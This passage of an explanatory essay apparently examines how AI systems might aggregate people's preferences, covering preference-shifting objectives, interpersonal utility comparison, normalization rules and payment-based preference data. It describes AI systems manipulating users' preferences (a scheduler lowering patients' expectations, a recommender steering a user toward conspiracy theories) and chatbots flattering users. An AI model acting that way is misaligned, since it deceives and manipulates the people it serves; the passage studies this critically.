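The assumption that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want is hardly controversial, and it rules out the most alarming explanations. Chess also has an agreed aim. The clinic's cases are harder because reasonable people disagree about which part of the behaviour is the mistake. Knowing that a patient has limited attention helps the scheduler interpret a pre-ticked box, but not work out whether the woman who says she doesn't mind waiting has low expectations or an easy-going temperament.

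### When the system changes what people want

Harsanyi's theorem takes everyone's preferences as fixed. An AI system that talks to people every day may change their preferences, and a system that maximises satisfaction can raise it by making people easier to satisfy. Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda mould people's preferences to suit those in power. He also asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035 or some average of the two.

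The clinic's scheduler could have this incentive. Suppose each patient now waits 120 minutes per visit, and the scheduler tries to minimise total annoyance. Each minute of waiting counts as 1 unit of annoyance for groups 2 and 3 and 1.2 units for group 1. The scheduler can also send group 1 regular messages explaining that long waits are normal, which lower that group's annoyance to 0.5 units a minute.

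| What the scheduler does | Annoyance under plan A | Annoyance under plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no messages | 180.8 | 180 |
| Sends the messages | 97.5 | 127.5 |

If the scheduler could not send messages, it would narrowly choose plan C. Messages make plan A score much higher, so the scheduler persuades group 1 to expect little and then gives it little. Group 1 may be sincerely content with the result, but the scheduler has created an adaptive preference and counted it as a success.

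Carroll, Russell and colleagues model such cases by letting a person's reward function vary with their state of mind. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 a day and being shown the theories at −100. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values seeing more at 100 a day and being left alone at −100. If we judge each day by his preferences at the time, leaving him alone for five days gives a total of 50, while showing him the theories every day gives −100 + 4 × 100 = 300.

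They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, or might already be using without realising it:

| Objective | Preferences that count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Converts Bob, because four good days outweigh a bad one |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Permits any influence that the person later approves of |
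| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Prevents people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people to improve on that path, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the system with little it may do |
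| Myopic reward | Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Favours clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's moral judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Optimizing for a person's starting preferences can also fail, even though a system that does so gains nothing directly from altering them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he grew miserable.

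Some existing systems are trained on objectives similar to those in the table. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

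Unambiguous desirability applies the unanimity premise to the different people that one person might become. The system may influence Bob only if every possible Bob would be at least as well off, by his own standards, as he would be without the system. Among the options that pass this test, the system picks one that no other improves on for every possible Bob. In this case, only leaving him alone passes, which seems right.

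Now suppose an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and lying on the sofa, to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired, but once she is energetic she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of at least some nudging for Diana and no conspiracy theories for Bob, yet any objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The relevant differences are how the person changes and what they change into, which are the sort of circumstances the critics wanted a system to consider.

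A defender could again write the missing circumstance into the utility function by making the person's state of mind part of the outcome. Carroll and colleagues show that this is always possible, because an ordinary fixed reward function can reproduce whatever scores a designer gives to complete histories of events and states of mind. But the designer still has to decide what those scores should be. If she scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, she has chosen real-time reward, under which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

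In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and ask how to govern it. They find unambiguous desirability too cautious because inaction always passes its test. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, produce a life she endorses afterwards, change her preferences only so much and so fast, avoid worsening her factual errors, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The limit on influence compares her preferences under the system with those under some baseline:

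$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step,}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two at time *t*. For an educational system, they suggest that the baseline might be a human tutor.

These limits would probably protect Bob, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate. They protect group 1 less well. The scheduler's messages may be true, since long waits are normal at many public clinics, and the patients may endorse the outcome afterwards because the messages changed their preferences. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, and final reward has the same weakness. The remaining safeguard is the influence budget *B*. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, but they leave designers to choose one and to decide how large *B* should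 be. They also concede that how people would have developed anyway is a poor standard for comparison when that development already reflects discrimination or addiction.

### How much of the criticism survives

Utility functions can represent circumstances, and critics go too far if they deny this. With fine enough outcomes or a long enough history, a utility function can represent any pattern of behaviour, and an engineer who knows which circumstances matter can include them. But the formalism is equally compatible with every choice of circumstances, so making that choice requires further judgements. Broome needs a view about good reasons, Harsanyi one about malice, Armstrong and Mindermann one about what counts as a mistake, and Carroll and colleagues one about legitimate influence. The critics are therefore right that interpretation has to come before adding up utilities, and that some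 of this interpretation is moral.

These objections apply to the Nash product and maximin as much as to addition, because all three need the same interpreted utilities and are equally easy to game. A scheduler that tried to minimize the annoyance of the most annoyed group would also send the messages to group 1 and then choose plan A, which brings the highest figure down to 59.5, compared with 60 under plan C and 69 under plan B. Voting rules have the same weakness if the system can change how people vote.

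A rule against persuading patients to expect less would work better here than a different formula, as long as the scheduler treats the rule as a limit on its actions. If the designers instead add the patients' dislike of manipulation to the total as another term, a large enough drop in annoyance could outweigh it, and the messages that lower patients' expectations might also teach them to stop minding the manipulation.

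## Whether strength of preference can be compared between people

Suppose the clinic has interpreted every patient's answers correctly and decided which preferences to count. Before adding them up, it still needs to know how a unit on one patient's scale compares with a unit on another's. Say Ann gives option P a utility of 1 and option Q a utility of 0, while Bob gives P 0 and Q 0.8. P wins by 1 to 0.8. If we double Bob's numbers, Q wins by 1.6 to 1. Bob would still rank the options the same way and accept the same gambles, so the clinic can't determine from his choices which set of numbers to use.

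Which option has the larger total depends on the units but not on the zero points, since adding 10 to both of Bob's numbers would raise both totals equally. As Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), utilitarians have to compare different people's gains and losses in utility, while maximin requires comparing their levels. Maximin picks Q if we add 10 to Ann's original numbers, because Bob is then worse off than Ann under both options, but it picks P if we add 10 to Bob's instead.

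### Robbins, Harsanyi and the concert ticket

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. He later told a story about an official who explained Bentham's ideas to a Brahmin, who answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but couldn't see how to prove him wrong.

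An article in Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not dismiss comparisons of utility between people as meaningless, though many readers think he did. He called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and was willing to count everyone equally, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption rather than a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". The implications are larger for anyone writing a scheduler that adds utilities, because someone must choose a unit for each patient before it can run.

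Harsanyi thought that people make these comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will consider which friend would enjoy it most. To do so, he puts himself in each friend's position and allows for differences in upbringing, experience and temperament. Harsanyi wrote this as

$$U_i(A) = V(A, R_i),$$

where *A* is a situation, $R_i$ lists the characteristics that explain person *i*'s tastes, and *V* stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know little about *V*, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. Harsanyi admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

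This works only if *V* describes satisfaction itself. If *V* merely predicts choices, doubling it for everyone with Bob's characteristics doesn't change its predictions. We then need other evidence to compare people, such as their facial expressions, their health or what they say about their lives. Such evidence can show that a broken leg is worse for Ann than a paper cut is for Bob, but it rarely shows how many times worse.

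### Rough comparisons

A ratio may not be necessary. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that people often make judgements that require some comparability between utilities but not full comparability. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't say how his pleasure compares with any one Roman's loss. Sen's approach allows the weights on each person's utility to vary within a range, and ranks one option above another only if it has the larger total throughout that range.

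Suppose the clinic counts each of group 1's minutes as *k* units and everyone else's as one. The totals are 202 + *k* for plan A, 102 + 51*k* for plan B and 150 + 45*k* for plan C. Plan C has the highest total when *k* is between about 1.2 and 8, so the clinic could choose it knowing only that waiting is two to five times as bad for group 1 as for everyone else.

The method doesn't always give an answer. In the example of P and Q, Q has the larger total if one of Bob's units is worth more than 1.25 of Ann's. If we know only that it is worth between 0.5 and 2 of Ann's, we can't use the method to rank P and Q.

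### Setting a common scale by rule

A decision-maker who needs an answer can adopt a rule for setting everyone's scale. The equal-range rule, which Karni and Weymark used, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. The equal-variance rule rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's are equally spread out around their own average. These rules can lead to different decisions.

Suppose Ann and Bob have to share one of ten appointment times. Ann has one favourite time, dreads another, and doesn't mind which of the other eight they get. Bob can easily manage five of the times but can hardly manage the other five.

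| Times | Ann | Bob | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Five that suit Bob | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Three others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| The one Ann dreads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling both people's utilities to equal range leads to a time that suits Bob, while scaling them to equal variance leads to Ann's favourite. Ann's utilities are the same for most of the times, so equal variance stretches her scale and gives her few strong preferences more weight.

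Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favour equal variance. They mainly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think the same methods could be used to compare people's preferences. They want each theory or person to have "equal say". Equal range doesn't achieve this because it gives someone whose options are all either wonderful or terrible more influence than someone with a few extreme options and many middling ones. Sen had objected to equal range because other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities add up to 1.

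The result of equalizing variance also depends on which options are listed. If the clinic drops the three times that suit neither patient, Bob's utilities are scaled up relative to Ann's, and a time that suits him wins by 4.1 to 3.7. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid this by setting scales across all the decisions that might arise. Setting them separately for each decision can also produce cycles between decisions. But they concede that their method is much harder to use, and a clinic would have to know how each patient ranks options it will never offer.

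Another proposal, dating to Francis Edgeworth in 1881, uses the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* defends it as "one person one vote" adjusted for people's needs. Under this rule, a patient who notices finer differences in waiting times would have more influence on the schedule.

AI researchers already have to make such choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes averaging the weights that stakeholders place on different considerations, after scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. It notes that this "requires fixing a common normalization" and that the weights could add up to 1 instead. Suppose one person cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and waiting time. In the average, survival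 counts three times as much as waiting time if each person's weights add up to 1, but about 2.4 times as much if their squares do.

### Utility monsters and envy

If people's utilities are fully comparable, maximizing their sum can mean giving one person nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection in 1974 with his utility monster, a being that gains far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. If an apple is worth 1 unit of utility to each ordinary person and 100 to the monster, a utilitarian gives the monster every apple. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, lists utility monsters among the problems for a robot that serves many humans.

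Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a possible reply, that fairness might justify shrinking the utility monster's scale before adding, even if its preferences really are stronger. If everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range, the monster has no more influence than anyone else, but a patient in agony also has no more influence than someone who only wants a nicer chair. A planner who wants to restrain the monster but still help the patient needs to know why their utilities are so large, and a scaling rule doesn't use that information.

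Russell also raises preferences for being better off than others. Write *a* for Ann's own comfort and *b* for Bob's. If Ann cares as much about being ahead of Bob as about her own comfort, and Bob cares only about his own, the total is

$$\underbrace{a + (a-b)}_{\text{Ann}} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{Bob}} = 2a.$$

Bob's comfort no longer affects the total. If Ann cared any more about being ahead, a system could raise the total by making Bob uncomfortable. Russell proposes giving no weight to pride, envy or sadism, which would restore the total to *a* + *b*. But it may be hard to tell which preferences to remove. A patient in group 1 who resents waiting longer than everybody else may be envious, or may have a fair complaint about the schedule.

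### When one person cannot compare

Strength of preference can also be unclear within one person. The emigrant who must choose between political freedom with a risk of poverty and material security without freedom may be unable to say which is better, and this isn't the same as being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a $100 moving grant would be enough to make her go. If she still can't choose, although she would rather emigrate with the grant than without it, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has argued that sometimes neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good.

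No single set of utilities can represent her preferences. Staying would need the same utility as emigrating with the grant and emigrating without it, but the grant makes emigrating better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving options several utilities, or a range, and they cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences.

Training data usually hide these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that annotators generally have to choose one of the alternatives and cannot answer that they are incomparable. Suppose the emigrant picks at random whenever staying is an option, but always chooses emigrating with the grant over emigrating without it. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would score emigrating with the grant above staying and predict that she would choose it over staying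 68% of the time, even though she has no preference between the two.

A sum of utilities can sometimes rank two options even when one of the people involved can't. For example, emigrating might be worth anywhere from 3 units less to 3 units more to a woman than staying, depending on how she weighs freedom against security. If her husband would gain 2 units, the total change lies between −1 and 5, which doesn't settle whether the couple should go. If he would gain 4, it lies between 1 and 7, so they should. Adding more people with ranges like hers makes the total range wider. These ranges don't cancel the way random errors tend to, because random errors scatter around a true value and her range doesn't contain a hidden true value.

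### Asking annotators what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to measure strength of preference for AI training. They first proved that no training method that uses only choices between replies can always find the most preferred chatbot. For example, two chatbots may differ on two prompts, with one giving better medical advice and the other writing with more style. Two developers agree about which reply to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their choices between replies are identical, so a method that uses only these choices must select the same chatbot for both, and one developer will get the chatbot they like less.

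Whitfill and Slocum add that how often people choose one response over another doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling mistake as well as dangerous medical advice, even though the advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to measure how often people choose each response.

They therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical, and the labelers reported that each question took roughly 6% to 10% longer. Instead of fitting rewards to wins and losses, the researchers chose the rewards that minimise

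$$\sum_i \big(r(y_i') - r(y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the payment for replacing reply $y_i$ with $y_i'$. An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each.

In one experiment, labelers compared two simple models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. A method trained on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimisation, which used only choices. In the 48 cases where the methods gave different results, the payment method favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for direct preference optimisation.

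The researchers then trained a full language model on the payment data. It produced the preferred reply about as often as a model trained on choices (52% against 51%), but did better when the researchers gave more weight to prompts with higher payments (57% against 53%). It did worse where the replies differed only in style. This suggests that payments help a model prioritise, although the weighted test favours a model trained on payments.

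These results concern strength of preference within one point of view. Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy a single developer's preferences, not to combine different people's preferences. Before pooling the payments, they divided each labeler's payments by the standard deviation of that labeler's payments, which is the equal-variance rule. They justify this with a theorem that rescaling doesn't change what a preference recommends. That is true of one person's preferences, but rescaling one person's utilities can change the result when we add them to someone else's, as the example of P and Q showed.

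*ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength of preference from signals that are easier to collect, such as how long annotators take to answer. It uses these signals only for local comparisons, so it doesn't assume that a given delay means the same thing everywhere. It therefore doesn't provide a common scale for different people either.

### Dollars as a common unit

A dollar matters more to some people than to others, so money is not a common unit for comparing their preferences. A well-paid patient might offer $50 to avoid an hour's wait, while a patient who would lose wages she needs for rent can offer only $5. A scheduler that added up the offers would count the first patient's hour ten times as much, even if the second patient's wait does more harm. Dividing each patient's offers by their standard deviation removes the effect of wealth if richer patients offer proportionally more for everything,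 but it also removes any real difference in how much patients care overall.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show that adding up money measures of utility can go wrong even when all the measures use the same reference prices. They call people's utilities comparable if some transfer, perhaps of a complicated bundle of goods, would raise everyone's utility by the same amount. They give an example with three households and two taxes that raise equal revenue. The households' money measures are not comparable in this sense, and adding them favours one tax, while adding comparable utilities favours the other.

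### Whether other rules avoid the comparison

Critics who reject adding up utilities because nobody can compare them between people need a rule that doesn't make such comparisons in another way. Sen proved that measuring strength of preference within each person does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem unless we can also compare people or relax another condition. Borda count and the equal-range sum avoid the theorem by letting the ranking of two options depend on other options. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that this brings back comparisons between people. Borda count treats one step in Ann's ranking as equal to one step in Bob's. The equal-range sum compares gains and losses as fractions of each person's range.

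A simple majority vote counts a mild preference and a desperate one equally. People can defend this as giving everyone equal political power without believing that the preferences are equally strong. Contractualists have more difficulty avoiding comparisons between people. In Scanlon's example, rescuing Jones from a television station's transmitter room would interrupt a football broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon can justify the rescue only by judging that an hour of electric shocks is worse for Jones than missing fifteen minutes of football is for a viewer.

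The Nash product avoids choosing a unit, but it still needs an agreed fallback for each person. If Ann and Bob would each have a utility of −1 without an agreement, P wins by 2 to 1.8, and stretching Bob's scale doesn't change the winner. If Bob's fallback were −0.2 instead, Q would win by 1 to 0.4.

Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, the equal-range sum and the Nash product of gains over the worst possible outcome are all sums of comparable utilities, but in different units. For the Nash product, the utilities are the logarithms of each person's gain, so doubling Ann's gain counts the same as doubling Bob's. Preferences alone do not determine which unit to use.

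Bob also has a reason to claim a better fallback than he has, since this could make his favourite option win. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong treats Nash bargaining as one way to set a common scale, and notes that no such method is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.
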